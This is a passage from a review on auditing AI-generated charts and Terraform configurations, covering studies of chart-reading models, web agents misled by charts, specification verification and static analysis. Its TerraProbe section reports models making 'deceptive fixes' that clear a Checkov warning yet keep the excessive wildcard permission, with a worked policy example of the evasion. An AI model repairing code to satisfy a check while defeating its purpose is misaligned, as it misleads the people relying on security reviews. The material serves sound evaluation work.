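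Later work with newer models is less encouraging. In *LLMs have Visualization Literacy*, Seto, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash a test of ordinary chart reading, with new charts and questions so that the models couldn't rely on memory. The models did better overall than the general public had on the original test. The researchers then showed them 2,855 misleading charts as images, along with a list of misleaders and their definitions, and asked which ones were present. All three models did poorly, so a model that reads charts well may still be bad at auditing them.

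The models did especially badly when the cause of the problem wasn't visible in the image. For line charts of cherry-picked data, and for bar, line and area charts that aggregated data inappropriately, every model's typical answer had almost nothing in common with the correct one. A bar that shows a misleading average looks like any other bar, but the specification at least contains the word `mean`.

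The models also reported problems in sound charts. Seto and colleagues removed the misleading element from 285 charts and asked the models again. Claude named 250 misleaders in the corrected charts, GPT 418 and Gemini 625, or about 0.9 to 2.2 per chart. Some of these flags may be fair, because the charts may have had other faults. But a reviewer that reports two problems in a typical sound chart would overwhelm an auditor with false alarms.

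Other reviewers make the opposite error and accept flawed charts. *ChartJudgeBench* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models judge charts. Gemini 3 Pro picked the better of two charts 95.0% of the time, and the researchers counted a choice only if it stayed the same when they swapped the order. That score may overstate the model's ability, because the researchers had used Gemini 3 Pro to insert the flaws. When the model had to accept or reject a single chart, its accuracy fell to 79.1% for edited charts and 75.6% for reproductions. It accepted 36% of the edits and 42% of the reproductions that experts had rejected. Auditors usually have to do this harder task, because they have no better version of the chart for comparison.

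The form of the question may explain part of the contrast. A model given a long list of possible faults is likely to name some, while one asked for a single verdict can approve a chart that looks about right. This is only a guess, because the two studies used different models and charts. Anyone planning to rely on a reviewer can easily test it first on a few charts known to be sound or faulty.

### When nobody asks for an audit

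In all these experiments, the model was asked to check a chart. AI agents also encounter charts while doing other tasks, and Li, Han and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *When Charts Deceive Web Agents*. Their benchmark, MisVisAgentBench, has 140 pairs of tasks on simulated websites. In each task, an agent opens a dashboard, looks at a chart, chooses an action on a form (such as which region to handle first) and submits it. The tasks in a pair differ only in the chart, which is clean in one and misleading in the other. The correct answer can still be worked out from the misleading chart.

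Thirteen agents completed an average of 77.4% of the tasks with clean charts and 43.2% with misleading ones. In 616 of the 689 cases where an agent succeeded with the clean chart but failed with the misleading one, it took the wrong action that the distortion was meant to suggest. Skill with clean charts offered limited protection. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score with clean charts, 87.1%, but fell to 45.0% with misleading ones. The most successful agent with misleading charts, Claude Opus 4.8, completed 54.3% of the tasks.

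A general warning about misleading charts helped only slightly, with success on such charts rising from 40.8% to 45.6% for the six agents that received one. In one successful run, an agent first selected groundwater as the larger source, then listed the values as 41.2% for surface water and 29.8% for groundwater, and changed its answer. An auditor would want such an agent to go back to the numbers, and a specification with its data would supply them directly. Li and colleagues gave the agents only screenshots and summaries of the page, so it is unknown whether the specification would have prevented these errors.

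### People checking generated work

People who check AI-generated analyses by eye often need a different picture from the one the AI made. Hugie, Irger and colleagues (2026), in *How Spatial Biologists Direct and Verify AI-Assisted Analyses*, observed ten scientists using an AI agent to analyse their own tissue images. All ten inspected images to check its work. None of the 75 visualizations the agent produced was interactive, and they often didn't show what the scientist needed. To judge whether a program has outlined cells correctly, for example, a scientist compares the output with its source by laying the outlines over the original tissue image and looking closely at individual cells. Four of the ten opened their data in a separate image viewer to do such checks, and one of them got a working view only 24 minutes after the first failed attempt.

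Whether people read the code depends partly on whether they can. Hugie and colleagues describe a study by Gu and colleagues in which 22 analysts checked AI-generated analyses and could see the code, explanations, charts and data tables. Those who were comfortable with code read it, while others preferred the explanations or went back to the original data. In a survey of researchers by O'Brien and colleagues, less experienced programmers trusted the AI tool's ability more than their own, while experienced programmers trusted their own ability more. Both groups described much the same checks.

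The closest evidence on reviewers who can't read code comes from *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Ten marketing and sales professionals with no professional experience of programming or data science reviewed eight AI-generated analyses of a fictional company's sales. They saw a plain-language account of the methods and results but not the code. They knew that the AI often made mistakes, and the three who were best at finding flaws would earn a bonus.

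The ten participants, all marketing professionals, found some flaws, including technical ones, but they caught no flaw consistently, and all of them missed some that could have led to a bad decision. Many of the missed flaws required no technical knowledge to spot. For example, one analysis looked for the causes of sudden peaks in sales but ignored holidays, and most participants didn't notice. They were better at spotting a wrong step than a missing one. One chief marketing officer complained that, with no data or illustration to go on, "we're just supposed to trust the results."

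A second survey, of 18 people, tested a clearer layout. One task asked how much sales would rise if the company chose the best price between $800 and $1,200, but the AI had tested only $1,000. Five of the ten people in the first survey noticed this. When Virk and Liu divided the explanation into separate steps, eight of nine did. When they also listed alternative methods for each step, only four of nine did, possibly because the extra technical text distracted readers. These groups are small, but the results suggest that layout can make an obvious flaw much easier to see.

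The real situation is probably worse than these surveys suggest, because Virk and Liu had checked every explanation against the code and corrected it where necessary, while ordinary users get whatever the model writes. *How Scientists Use Large Language Models to Program* (2025) points out that judging code by the model's own explanation is circular, and that checking the output by eye works less well as the data grows. Automated tests don't avoid the problem either, because developers rarely write tests before they prompt an AI tool, according to *Humans are Missing from AI Coding Agent Research* (2026). The tests therefore arrive with the code, and users have to check those as well.

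None of these studies gave the same non-programmers the specification in one condition and the picture in another, so nobody can tell from them which one such reviewers should get. The answer may also depend on the kind of specification. Someone who couldn't follow forty lines of Python might still learn to look for `"domain": [50, 55]` in a Vega-Lite file, especially with the chart beside it. An experiment to check this would be cheap and would test one of the main practical arguments for declarative specifications.

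## Obtaining the specification that produced the artifact

An auditor cannot always obtain the specification that produced a chart. Sometimes none exists, because an image model drew the chart directly. Sometimes the chart's maker has one but doesn't release it. Even an auditor who receives a specification may have reason to doubt that it produced the chart.

### Charts with no specification

An image model such as Google's Nano Banana Pro turns a written request directly into a picture. It produces no plotting code that an auditor could read to see which number set the height of a bar.

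*When AI Lies with Charts* (2026) examined 100 infographics that Nano Banana Pro made on 20 themes. A human expert and an AI model labelled them using Lo and colleagues' taxonomy of misleading features in web charts, and found at least one misleading element in 99. The recurring problems were invented data, inconsistent encodings, unsuitable chart types, incomplete charts and misleading framing. Visual design errors were about as common as in the web charts, but dubious data and internal contradictions stood out.

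One misleading element is a low threshold. The taxonomy has 74 categories, according to *Is this chart lying to me?*, and some, such as a missing title, make a chart harder to read without distorting it. The invented data is more worrying because an auditor can't tell from a picture whether a number came from a survey or the model, and here there is no query or data file to check.

Supplying the data helps, but it doesn't guarantee an accurate infographic. *IGenBench* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) put a complete data table into each of 600 prompts. It split each prompt into yes/no questions about the picture, such as whether it had the requested title, and added questions on whether every data item appeared, in the right order and at the right size. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered all 5,259 questions, and any ambiguity counted as a failure. Nano Banana Pro passed 90% of the questions, but only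 49% of its infographics passed every question. One prompt asked for 15 bubbles and the model drew 16. Seedream 4.5 came second, passing 61% of the questions, and 6% of its infographics passed every question.

The gap between 90% and 49% arises mostly because an infographic had about nine questions. If failures were independent, a 90% pass rate per question would leave about 40% of infographics with no failures. A high score on single checks is therefore weak evidence that a whole chart is right.

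An auditor can use this method and treat the request as a substitute for the specification. This works well only if the request contains the data. A request like "make an infographic about coffee drinking" gives the auditor nothing to check the numbers against. The automatic answers also need spot checks. Gemini's scores correlated strongly with people's (0.90), but that correlation was calculated from averages over samples of 25, so it doesn't show how often a single answer was right.

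Asking for code instead of an image avoids much of the problem. *PaperBanana* (2026) compared the two methods for statistical plots and found that an image model's plots looked better but contained more invented numbers and repeated elements. *Math-Vision Diagrams* (2026) found that two Nano Banana models produced an image almost every time, while models that wrote code produced a working diagram in 71% to 93% of cases. However, a script that crashes leaves no chart to mislead a reader, while an image model produces a picture even when the numbers in it are wrong.

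### Reading axes and values from a picture

When a specification exists but the auditor can't get it, parts of it may be recoverable from the picture. The basic calculation is simple. If the axis label *v₁* is at pixel row *p₁* and the label *v₂* is at row *p₂*, a bar that ends at row *p* has the value

*v₁* + (*p* − *p₁*)(*v₂* − *v₁*)/(*p₂* − *p₁*).

Suppose that in an image of the satisfaction chart, the label 50 is at row 400 and the label 55 is at row 100, counting from the top. North's bar ends at row 280, so its value is 50 + (−120 × 5)/(−300) = 52. South's bar ends at row 160, which gives 54. (On a log scale, the same calculation applies to the logarithms of the labels.)

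The result depends heavily on the labels. If the software misreads the 50 as a 0, the same bars come out as 22 and 44. South would then be twice as good as North in the recovered data, so the chart would look accurate and the auditor would miss the truncated axis they were looking for.

In an interactive tool such as WebPlotDigitizer, a person marks the axis labels and clicks on each bar or point. For *Making Multimodal LLMs Reliable Chart Data Extractors* (2026), He, Peng and colleagues interviewed five people who often extract data from charts. All five mainly used such tools because they could see where each extracted point lay on the chart, though they found the clicking tedious. Four had tried giving the picture to a language model and judged the results unreliable. One reported that models often repeat a value over several cells in a row. A wrong number in the right cell is harder to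 notice than a missing row.

ReVision, an automatic system from 2011, identified a chart's type, then extracted the marks and data from bar and pie charts. *What You See Is What You Get* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) describes DePlot, from 2023, as a single model that converts a chart image into a text table, which a language model can then reason about. General models can now do this too, but when He and colleagues tested widely used ones on charts without printed values, most got the rows and columns right but the numbers wrong. The researchers improved a small model by training it to locate single marks within a coordinate system before training it to produce full tables.

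An auditor can also ask the same model to read the chart several times. Berkane, Wang and Majumder (2026), in *Self-Ensembling Vision-Language Models for Chart Data Extraction*, combine repeated readings cell by cell, which improved accuracy by up to a relative 23% on their harder benchmark. The spread between readings also shows which cells are doubtful. Close agreement is weaker evidence that a value is correct, since a model can misread an axis label the same way each time.

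Infographics also require matching each number to its label. *ChartGalaxy++* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) asked ten models to list every element in an infographic and group those that belong together, such as a country's name, flag, bar and price. GPT-6 Astra, the best of the ten, scored 95.6 out of 100 for the wording of the text it found, but 50.3 for grouping. A small model trained on the paper's own dataset scored 85.1 for grouping. Part of its lead may come from learning the dataset's conventions, because elements can often be grouped in more than one reasonable way. Still, a grouping mistake can attach a correctly read price to the wrong country.

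### Linting a recovered axis: the Misviz experiment

The rule checkers described earlier need a specification or its data. *Is this chart lying to me?* tested whether a linter can work from a recovered axis instead. Its benchmark, Misviz, contains 2,604 real charts from an existing research collection, a website that mocks bad charts, and two Reddit communities. About 70% have one to three of 12 types of misleaders, and the rest have none.

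Real charts from the web rarely come with their code, so the researchers also made 57,665 synthetic charts in Matplotlib from tables published by Our World in Data. Each has at most one misleader. They saved the code and data table for each chart and, for charts with axes, a list of every tick mark with its axis, label, order and relative position.

The linter reads only this list of tick marks. In the satisfaction chart, the list for the y-axis would start at 50, which reveals the truncation. Equally spaced labels of 10, 20, 40 and 45 would reveal inconsistent tick intervals. The linter covers six of the 12 misleaders: truncated axes, inverted axes, dual axes, inconsistent tick intervals, uneven bins and items in an unconventional order. It can't detect misleaders that don't appear in the tick marks, such as 3D effects or bars whose sizes don't match their printed values.

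For charts without a saved list, the researchers trained DePlot on the synthetic charts to recover the tick marks from the picture. They compared the linter with language models that saw only the picture and a list of definitions. These are the results for deciding whether a chart was misleading at all, in percent:

| Method | Synthetic: precision | Synthetic: recall | Real: precision | Real: recall |
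|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linter with the true axes | 99.7 | 52.2 | – | – |
| Linter with recovered axes | 98.7 | 50.3 | 63.1 | 20.4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the picture | 72.7 | 77.4 | 84.5 | 94.3 |
| o3 with the picture | 78.4 | 69.2 | 86.6 | 90.1 |

Given the true axes, the linter was almost never wrong when it flagged a synthetic chart. It missed nearly half of the misleading ones, mainly because it has no rules for six of the misleaders. The linter did only slightly worse with axes recovered from the picture on these charts, which resembled the ones DePlot had trained on.

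On real charts, the linter did worse than random flagging. About 70% of these charts are misleading, so flagging them at random would give a precision of about 70%, but the linter's precision was 63.1%. The published figures imply that it flagged about 27% of the sound charts but only 20% of the misleading ones. The researchers attribute this to errors in recovering the axes. Real charts have much more varied axes than the synthetic ones, and the collection includes text in many languages and photographs of charts on paper. The linter applied the same rules as before, but DePlot often supplied a wrong list of tick marks.

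Better axis recovery would solve only part of this problem. The linter doesn't cover mismatches between sizes and printed values, which appear in 32% of the real charts, or 3D effects, which appear in 14%. Of the six misleaders it does cover, truncated axes appear in 9% of the charts and each of the others in at most 5%. Even with perfect axis recovery, the linter could correctly identify a misleader in at most about half of the misleading charts.

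GPT-4.1 and o3 could look for all 12 misleaders and didn't need a separate program to read the axis. They did worse on synthetic charts, which often have many tick marks. Of 30 sampled GPT-4.1 errors on synthetic charts, 14 came from misreading the axes, compared with 2 of 30 on real charts. Misapplied definitions caused nearly half the errors in both samples. For example, GPT-4.1 reported a dual axis in charts that only had several lines.

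The two models would be less useful to an auditor than their scores on real charts suggest. By the same arithmetic, GPT-4.1 wrongly flagged about 39% of the sound charts and o3 about 32%. If only one chart in five were faulty, o3's precision would fall to about 42%. The sound charts may also have been easier to recognize than those in a real audit, because they came from a Reddit community devoted to beautiful charts and a model could have picked up on their polish. Both models date from 2025, and newer ones may do better, although the newer models in the previous section also raised many false alarms.

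### Redrawing a chart from its recovered data

A recovered table can also be used to redraw the chart without the distortion. In *Protecting multimodal large language models against misleading visualizations*, Tonglet, Tuytelaars and colleagues (2025) first asked 19 models questions about 143 misleading charts. The models averaged 26.4% correct, barely above the 25.6% expected from guessing.

The researchers then tried six remedies on three mid-sized open models. To redraw a chart, the model extracts a table from the picture, a text-only model writes Matplotlib code to plot that table, and the new chart replaces the original. Matplotlib's default settings remove some misleaders automatically, including inverted axes and uneven tick intervals. Another remedy skips the new chart and gives only the table to the text-only model. These are the percentages of correct answers on the misleading charts:

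| Model | Original chart | Redrawn chart | Table alone | Original chart and table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2VL-7B | 22.4 | 32.2 | 42.0 | 28.0 |
| Ovis1.6-9B | 24.5 | 39.2 | 39.9 | 21.0 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 23.8 | 25.9 | 44.1 | 25.9 |

Redrawing helped two of the three models significantly. The table alone helped all three, but it also made two of them significantly worse at answering questions about sound charts, because the extraction introduced errors. Redrawing did not make any of the models significantly worse on sound charts. Providing the table alongside the original chart did not help significantly, apparently because the models relied on the picture. A warning that named the misleader didn't help significantly either.

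Stronger models may gain less from redrawing. It raised GPT5-mini's accuracy on misleading charts by 2.8 percentage points but lowered it on sound ones by 3.2. *Chart Deception in Vision-Language Models* (2026) used 1,600 paired charts to test a related approach, in which several AI agents base the answer on intermediate readings of the chart. This also made models harder to mislead.

Recovery tends to fail on the distortions that most need it. Tonglet and colleagues checked InternVL's tables by hand and found that 81% were right for charts with a truncated axis, but only 15.4% for inverted axes, 8.3% for 3D effects and none for dual axes. Some groups were small, and only eight charts had dual axes. The pattern makes sense because a truncated axis still has correct labels that a model can line up with each bar, while a dual-axis chart also requires it to match each line to the right axis.

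An auditor should therefore keep the original beside the redrawn chart. If the redrawn satisfaction chart has bars of 52 and 54 on an axis that starts at zero, comparing it with the original shows how much the truncation exaggerated the difference. If the values differ between the two charts, a recovery error may be the more likely explanation, and someone should check the labels by eye.

### What a picture cannot determine

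Even perfect recovery cannot always identify the original data, because different data can produce the same picture, as with the bar charts in the first section. This can also happen in a 3D scatter plot in which the viewer is at the origin and a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) appears on the page at (*x*/*z*, *y*/*z*). The points (1, 1, 2) and (2, 2, 4) both land at (0.5, 0.5), so they look identical if the software draws all markers alike. Niu and colleagues built thousands of pairs of 3D scatter plots this way. The two plots in each pair had different coordinates, and a pixel-by-pixel comparison confirmed that their pictures matched.

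The same loss occurs in ordinary charts. A pie chart of 10, 30 and 60 customers is identical to one of 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000, unless it prints the counts. Infinitely many sets of measurements can produce the same box plot, because it shows only the median, the quartiles and a few other values. Models do better when they are trained to recover only what the chart shows. On one set of histograms, a model trained to reproduce the bar heights scored 93.4 out of 100 for recovering them, while the same model trained to reproduce the raw samples scored 55.5.

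Recovered code can show an auditor the values 52 and 54, but not a filter that removed the angriest customers before the averages were calculated.

### Checking that a supplied specification is the real one

The specification that a chart's maker hands over might be an earlier draft or a cleaned-up version written for the auditor. The obvious test is *re-rendering*, which means running that specification on the supplied data and comparing the result with the chart under audit.

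The quickest comparison uses a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file. If two files have the same SHA-256 hash, a common kind, they can be treated as identical. Changing a single byte gives a completely different hash, so you can't tell from a mismatch how much the files differ. An image file can store the name and version of the software that made it, so two files with identical pixels can have different hashes.

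A fair comparison needs the same renderer because a new release can change how a chart looks, as the earlier Vega-Lite example showed. The maker should *pin* the software, which means recording the exact version of the renderer and of every library it uses. The maker should also record the fonts and any random seeds. Without the same seed, a script that randomly shifts points to keep them from overlapping will draw a different picture each time. If the script reads a live database, the auditor also needs a saved copy of the data.

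*A-RSI* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a rare test of how well this works. The researchers trained a vision model on puzzles generated by programs. Each program draws a picture and computes the answer from the same values. The researchers audited 1,000 of these puzzles, 200 from each of five groups: geometry, tables, counting and two kinds of chart. They reran the programs and compared the new images with the originals.

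In 800 cases, the whole image matched exactly, though the geometry, table and counting images needed an explicit font configuration. The other 200 images, all from one of the chart groups, never matched fully because of font differences that the researchers couldn't resolve. Comparing hashes alone would have rejected all 200. But the plotted regions matched in every case, and so did the category names and axis numbers when text-recognition software read them from the originals.

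The researchers had favourable conditions because they were auditing their own files and had the programs, the stored settings and a record of how each image was drawn. An outside auditor would probably get fewer exact matches. When the hashes don't match, the next step is to compare the pixels, then the plotted region without the text, and finally the positions of the bars and the numbers on the axis. A difference in lettering is usually harmless, but a bar of a different height needs an explanation.

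Re-rendering is better than reading the picture when both are possible. In the audit, rerunning the programs reproduced all 200 table images exactly, but text recognition disagreed with the stored numbers in 8 of them. The recognition software was probably at fault, and an auditor who relied on it would have had eight false alarms to investigate.

Liu and colleagues then planted four defects in each puzzle: a changed answer, altered image data, a changed question and a truncated image file. Their checks caught all 4,000 defects. This result is limited because each defect made one file disagree with another file or with a stored hash, which is what such checks detect. They did not test a false program that drew the right picture.

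Such a program is easy to write. If the original script had such a filter, the maker could instead send the auditor the short Vega-Lite specification from the first section, which has 52 and 54 typed in and draws the same chart. A successful re-rendering proves that the specification can produce the chart, which rules out an outdated draft that draws something else, but it doesn't prove that the maker used it.

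An auditor is harder to deceive with access to the raw data. If the auditor asks for the individual survey responses, the maker has to supply code that turns them into 52 and 54. The filter must then either appear in that code or have already been applied to the file. With an independent copy of the responses, the auditor could detect a file that had already been filtered.

Records from the time of production are stronger evidence. The system that draws the chart can store hashes of the specification, the data and the image together, so that an auditor can later check that the supplied files match. The chart's maker must not be able to rewrite this record, since anyone can compute a new hash for a substituted file.

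The same approach works for database queries. The auditor reruns the query on a saved copy of the data and compares the new result table with the original. SQL doesn't guarantee row order without an ORDER BY clause, so the auditor should sort both tables before hashing them.

The safest way to ensure that the reviewed specification is the one that produced the chart is for the auditor to render the chart. The maker submits the specification and data, and the auditor reviews them and then uses its own renderer to produce the chart that readers will see. This works only before publication and requires the maker's cooperation. But AI systems that write plotting code already pass it to a renderer, so an organization that runs such a system could add the review at that step.

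## Static analysis and the case of cloud configuration files

*Static analysis* means drawing conclusions about a program or specification from its text, without running it. Reviewing a specification before a renderer runs it is one form of this, and computer scientists have studied for decades what static analysis can guarantee. Cloud configuration files are a good test of how well it works on AI-written specifications, because free scanners already check these files and several research groups published results in 2026.

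### What static analysis can guarantee

An analyser is *sound* for a kind of fault if it never misses an instance, so a clean result proves that the fault is absent. It is *complete* if it never raises a false alarm. (Some researchers swap the two words.) Soundness means 100% recall on every possible input, and completeness means 100% precision. Each is easy to achieve alone, since an analyser that flags every file is sound and one that flags nothing is complete.

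In 1953 Henry Gordon Rice proved that no analyser for a general-purpose language such as Python can be sound, complete and guaranteed to finish. *Rice's theorem* covers any question about what a program does, as long as the answer is yes for some programs and no for others.

Suppose someone had a perfect checker for one fault, a bar chart whose axis leaves out zero. For any program that draws nothing, we could write a script that runs the program and then draws the truncated satisfaction chart. The script draws the misleading chart only if the program finishes, so we could use the checker to find out whether any such program finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general method can decide this, so the perfect checker can't exist.

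Analysers for general code must therefore miss some faults, raise some false alarms or sometimes give no answer. They can still be right about nearly every script people write. The theorem also doesn't apply to questions about the text alone, such as whether a script contains a call that sets the axis range.

The proof applies only to languages in which a program may run forever, and neither Vega-Lite nor Terraform's own language allows that. A Terraform file can repeat a resource, for example, but the number of copies must be determined before Terraform creates any. An analyser that has the file's inputs can expand the file into a finite list of resources and check each one. The check can be sound and complete for a rule such as "every storage bucket on this list has encryption turned on".

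That guarantee covers only what the file lists. Some values don't exist until the cloud provider creates a resource, and a Terraform file can call an outside script, which brings back the general problem of analyzing arbitrary code. Some questions are undecidable even in declarative languages, such as whether two SQL queries always return the same rows. Most scanners also guarantee less than the theory allows, because they match known patterns and a clean result shows only that no pattern matched.

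### When faults are rare

Even a sound analyser has low precision when faults are rare, as the chart example in the first section showed. Suppose a company has 10,000 storage buckets, 20 of which expose private data. A sound analyser flags all 20, but suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the other 9,980, or about 200 buckets. Only 20 of the 220 flags are right, a precision of 9%. At ten minutes per flag, someone would spend about 37 hours checking them all to find the 20 exposed buckets.

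In general, if a share *b* of the files is faulty, the scanner catches a share *r* of the faulty files, and it wrongly flags a share *f* of the sound ones, then

precision = *rb* / (*rb* + *f*(1 − *b*)).

Here *r* is 1, *b* is 0.002 and *f* is 0.02. The scanner already catches every faulty bucket, so better detection can't help. To make half its flags correct, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from 2% to about 0.2%, the same as the share of faulty buckets.

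Large rule sets produce more false alarms. If a scanner has 100 rules and each misfires on 1% of correct files, independently of the others, 63% of correct files will get at least one false alarm (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). Real rules overlap, so the actual figure would differ, but a scanner with hundreds of rules will flag most files for something.

### How far the comparison with charts holds

Chart specifications and cloud configurations are both declarative, and both depend on unstated defaults, but some chart faults can't be formally defined. "Anyone on the internet can read this bucket" can be defined in terms of the bucket's settings, the account's other policies and the provider's rules for combining them. "This bar chart's axis leaves out zero" also has a formal definition, but "this chart is misleading" does not, because it depends on who reads the chart and what they conclude. In the ChartAttack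 experiment described earlier, people who saw misleading charts still answered about 72% of the questions correctly. A chart linter can be sound for truncated axes, but soundness has no clear meaning for misleading charts in general.

Cloud security has a milder version of this problem. An open storage bucket is a fault if it holds survey responses but correct if it holds a public website's images, so someone has to state the bucket's purpose before the formal definition is useful. Experts also sometimes disagree on what matters. In *Compared to What?*, Shaw (2026) had three cloud-security practitioners score a sample of deployment tasks. Their agreement on whether a task was relevant to security testing was 0.059, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

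### From a Terraform file to a running service

Suppose the company from the satisfaction example keeps its survey responses in a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud, and a reporting program needs to read them. An AI system writes this permission policy:

```hcl
resource "aws_iam_policy" "report_reader" {
  name = "report-reader"
  policy = jsonencode({
    Version = "2012-10-17"
    Statement = [{
      Effect   = "Allow"
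      Action   = "s3:*"
      Resource = "*"
    }]
  })
}
```

The asterisks are wildcards, so the policy lets the reporting program do anything, including delete files, in every bucket in the account. The program only needed to read files in one bucket.

An auditor can check this configuration at several stages. A scanner can check the text itself. Checkov, a widely used free scanner, compares each resource with a library of rules and reports whether it passes or fails. Its rule CKV_AWS_355 forbids policies that allow `*` as the resource for actions that could be limited to particular resources, so it should flag this policy.

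The command `terraform validate` then checks that the settings exist, have the right type and refer to things the file defines. The wildcard policy passes because it is valid Terraform.

Next, `terraform plan` fills in the variables, compares the result with Terraform's record of what already exists, and lists everything it would create, change or destroy. Normally it also updates that record from the live resources. The plan is often easier to audit than the file. If an author assembles a policy from variables in three files, the plan usually shows the finished policy in one place. A few values, such as identifiers that the provider has yet to assign, appear only as "known after apply".

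Finally, `terraform apply` carries out the plan. The actions the reporting program can take then depend on the rest of the account, which exists in full only in the running service. Another policy in the account might deny some of the same actions or allow more.

### Repairs that clear the warning

People who use AI systems to write configuration files will also ask them to fix static analysis warnings. In *TerraProbe*, Alsaid, Nebolisa and Abbas (2026) tested what those fixes achieve. They gave three models a complete Terraform file and one Checkov warning, and asked for a minimal patch that addressed only that warning. The prompt didn't explain the warning's purpose, and each model got one attempt.

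The researchers planted a single security defect in each of 28 files and took 68 real configurations from public GitHub repositories. That gave 96 repairs per model, after they set aside ten cases in which the model returned a message that it could not make the repair. They ran five checks on every repair, and the table shows the percentage that passed each one.

| Check | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
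|---|---|---|---|
| The targeted warning is gone | 83.3 | 89.6 | 87.5 |
| Checkov reports no warnings at all | 10.4 | 8.3 | 12.5 |
| `terraform validate` succeeds | 90.6 | 93.8 | 95.8 |
| `terraform plan` succeeds | 39.6 | 43.8 | 48.0 |
| The new plan can be compared with the old one | 38.5 | 42.7 | 47.0 |

For Gemini, the main model in the study, 80 repairs removed the warning but only 10 produced a file with no warnings. Much of this drop is probably because real files often have several warnings, and the model was instructed to fix one and leave unrelated resources alone. In a file with several warnings, a repair that followed those instructions would fail the full scan.

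The low rate for plans is also weak evidence about the repairs. Terraform couldn't produce a plan for many of the real configurations in the test environment even before the model changed them, because it couldn't load their dependencies. When the researchers supplied some of the missing parts, the number of real-world repairs with comparable plans rose from 14 to 45 out of 68.

Reviewers examined the 37 Gemini repairs whose plans could be compared and judged whether each had removed the weakness behind the warning. All 23 repairs of planted defects had removed it. Of the 14 real-world repairs, 3 removed the weakness, 1 failed to clear the warning, and 10 cleared the warning but left the weakness in place. Alsaid and colleagues call these 10 repairs, 71.4% of the 14, *deceptive fixes*.

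Fourteen cases are very few, and the researchers' 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%. That interval treats the 14 as a random sample, but they were the configurations that worked in the test environment. Nine of the ten deceptive fixes concerned the same Checkov rule, so the result is closer to one repeated finding than to ten separate ones. Reviewers found no deceptive fixes among the 31 real-world repairs that the extra parts made comparable, which brings the rate across all 45 to 22%.

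GPT-4o left the weakness in 9 of 14 real-world cases and Claude in 8 of 14. Alsaid and colleagues found no significant difference between the models and so conclude that the problem is systemic. The similar counts fit that conclusion, but with 14 cases per model, even a large difference might not have been significant. All three models are also old.

### The gap between a check and its purpose

The nine similar cases involved wildcard permissions like the one in the example. In one of them, the model split a policy statement in two. Applied to the reporting program, such a repair would look like this:

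```hcl
Statement = [
  {
    Effect   = "Allow"
    Action   = "s3:GetObject"
    Resource = "arn:aws:s3:::survey-responses/*"
  },
  {
    Effect   = "Allow"
    Action   = "s3:*"
    Resource = "*"
  }
]
```

The new statement at the top grants exactly what the program needs. But Amazon's cloud combines everything the statements allow, so the program can still delete any file in the account. A rule that looked for the wildcard only in its original position would now pass the policy. A rule that checked every statement would catch this version, but if it searched only for a bare `*`, it would miss `arn:aws:s3:::*`, which also covers every bucket.

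The rule is meant to limit what the program can do, but the check looks for a text pattern that usually accompanies excessive permissions. People who write policies by hand rarely grant excessive permissions without producing that pattern, because they have no reason to rearrange a wildcard to avoid the check. A model asked to remove a warning does have a reason, and many different edits will remove the warning, including some that leave the permissions unchanged.

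Alsaid and colleagues define a deceptive fix by its outcome alone, so the term doesn't imply that the model meant to deceive anyone. Their classification includes deliberate evasion, but they observed no cases of it and note that identifying one would take evidence such as a record of the model's reasoning. They suggest three other explanations: the models learned from public code that merely satisfies scanners, the rule was narrower than its purpose, and the prompt never mentioned the purpose. They plan to test the last explanation by running the same repairs with a prompt that states the purpose.

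A mismatched rule identifier also affects the study's main result. The study identifies the wildcard rule as CKV2_AWS_11, but in Checkov's own list that identifier belongs to a rule requiring every virtual network to keep *flow logs*, which record its traffic. The wildcard rules are CKV_AWS_355 and CKV_AWS_356. The researchers may have written down the wrong identifier, but if the nine warnings were really about flow logs, a leftover wildcard wouldn't show that the repairs had failed.

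Other details are also inconsistent. The paper describes the deceptive fixes as passing all five checks, but nine of the ten triggered new Checkov warnings, so those nine can't have passed the full scan. It also reports that 80.0% of GPT-4o's nine deceptive fixes triggered new warnings, but no whole number of cases out of nine gives that percentage. The example above shows that a repair can satisfy a check while defeating its purpose, but how often models make such repairs remains uncertain.

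An auditor can narrow the gap with checks that test the purpose more directly. Alsaid and colleagues wrote a short filter that searches the finished plan for wildcard resources in every policy statement, and they report that it would flag all nine cases. It would also flag some legitimate policies, because certain actions, such as listing all the buckets in an account, accept only a wildcard. A policy simulator, which computes what a program may do under a set of policies, is a still more direct test. With it, an auditor can compare permissions before and after a repair, regardless of how the model arranged the text.

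### Security of newly generated files

Other studies tested files that models write from scratch. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, gave seven models 17 tasks, such as setting up an encrypted bucket or a private network. Each model wrote 510 files across different prompts and repeated runs.

Success at one stage didn't predict success at the next. GPT-5.4 had the highest share of valid files, 85.3%, but only 73.1% of those produced a plan, the lowest rate of the seven models. WizardCoder 33B, a small open model, wrote valid files 77.8% of the time, but none of them passed Checkov. Plan failures were often minor, since 346 of the 413 occurred because nobody had supplied a value for a variable the file declared. An auditor also needs those values, because they can determine whether the file produces a safe service.

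Whether a file counted as secure depended on the scanner. The researchers used Checkov and Trivy, another free scanner. With the most detailed prompts, which listed the rules that the file had to satisfy, Claude Opus 4 produced 134 valid files, of which 124 passed Trivy but only 31 passed Checkov. With prompts that didn't mention security, 4 of its files passed Trivy and none passed Checkov.

Vargas and colleagues counted only problems of medium severity or worse for Trivy, but a configuration failed Checkov if it broke any rule. The most common Checkov failures were missing event notifications and missing copies in a second region, and a bucket can lack both and still keep its data private. A low Checkov pass rate therefore makes the configurations look more dangerous than they are, and an auditor who treated every failed rule as a weakness would run into the false-alarm problem described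 earlier.

These figures include no comparison with human-written files. Shaw's benchmark adds one by running the same scanners on both. Twelve model configurations, some of them the same model with different reasoning settings, wrote 1,196 files for 100 tasks. Shaw used Checkov, Trivy and a third scanner, KICS, to scan these files and 634 human-written templates from three public repositories, then divided the number of warnings by the number of resources in each file.

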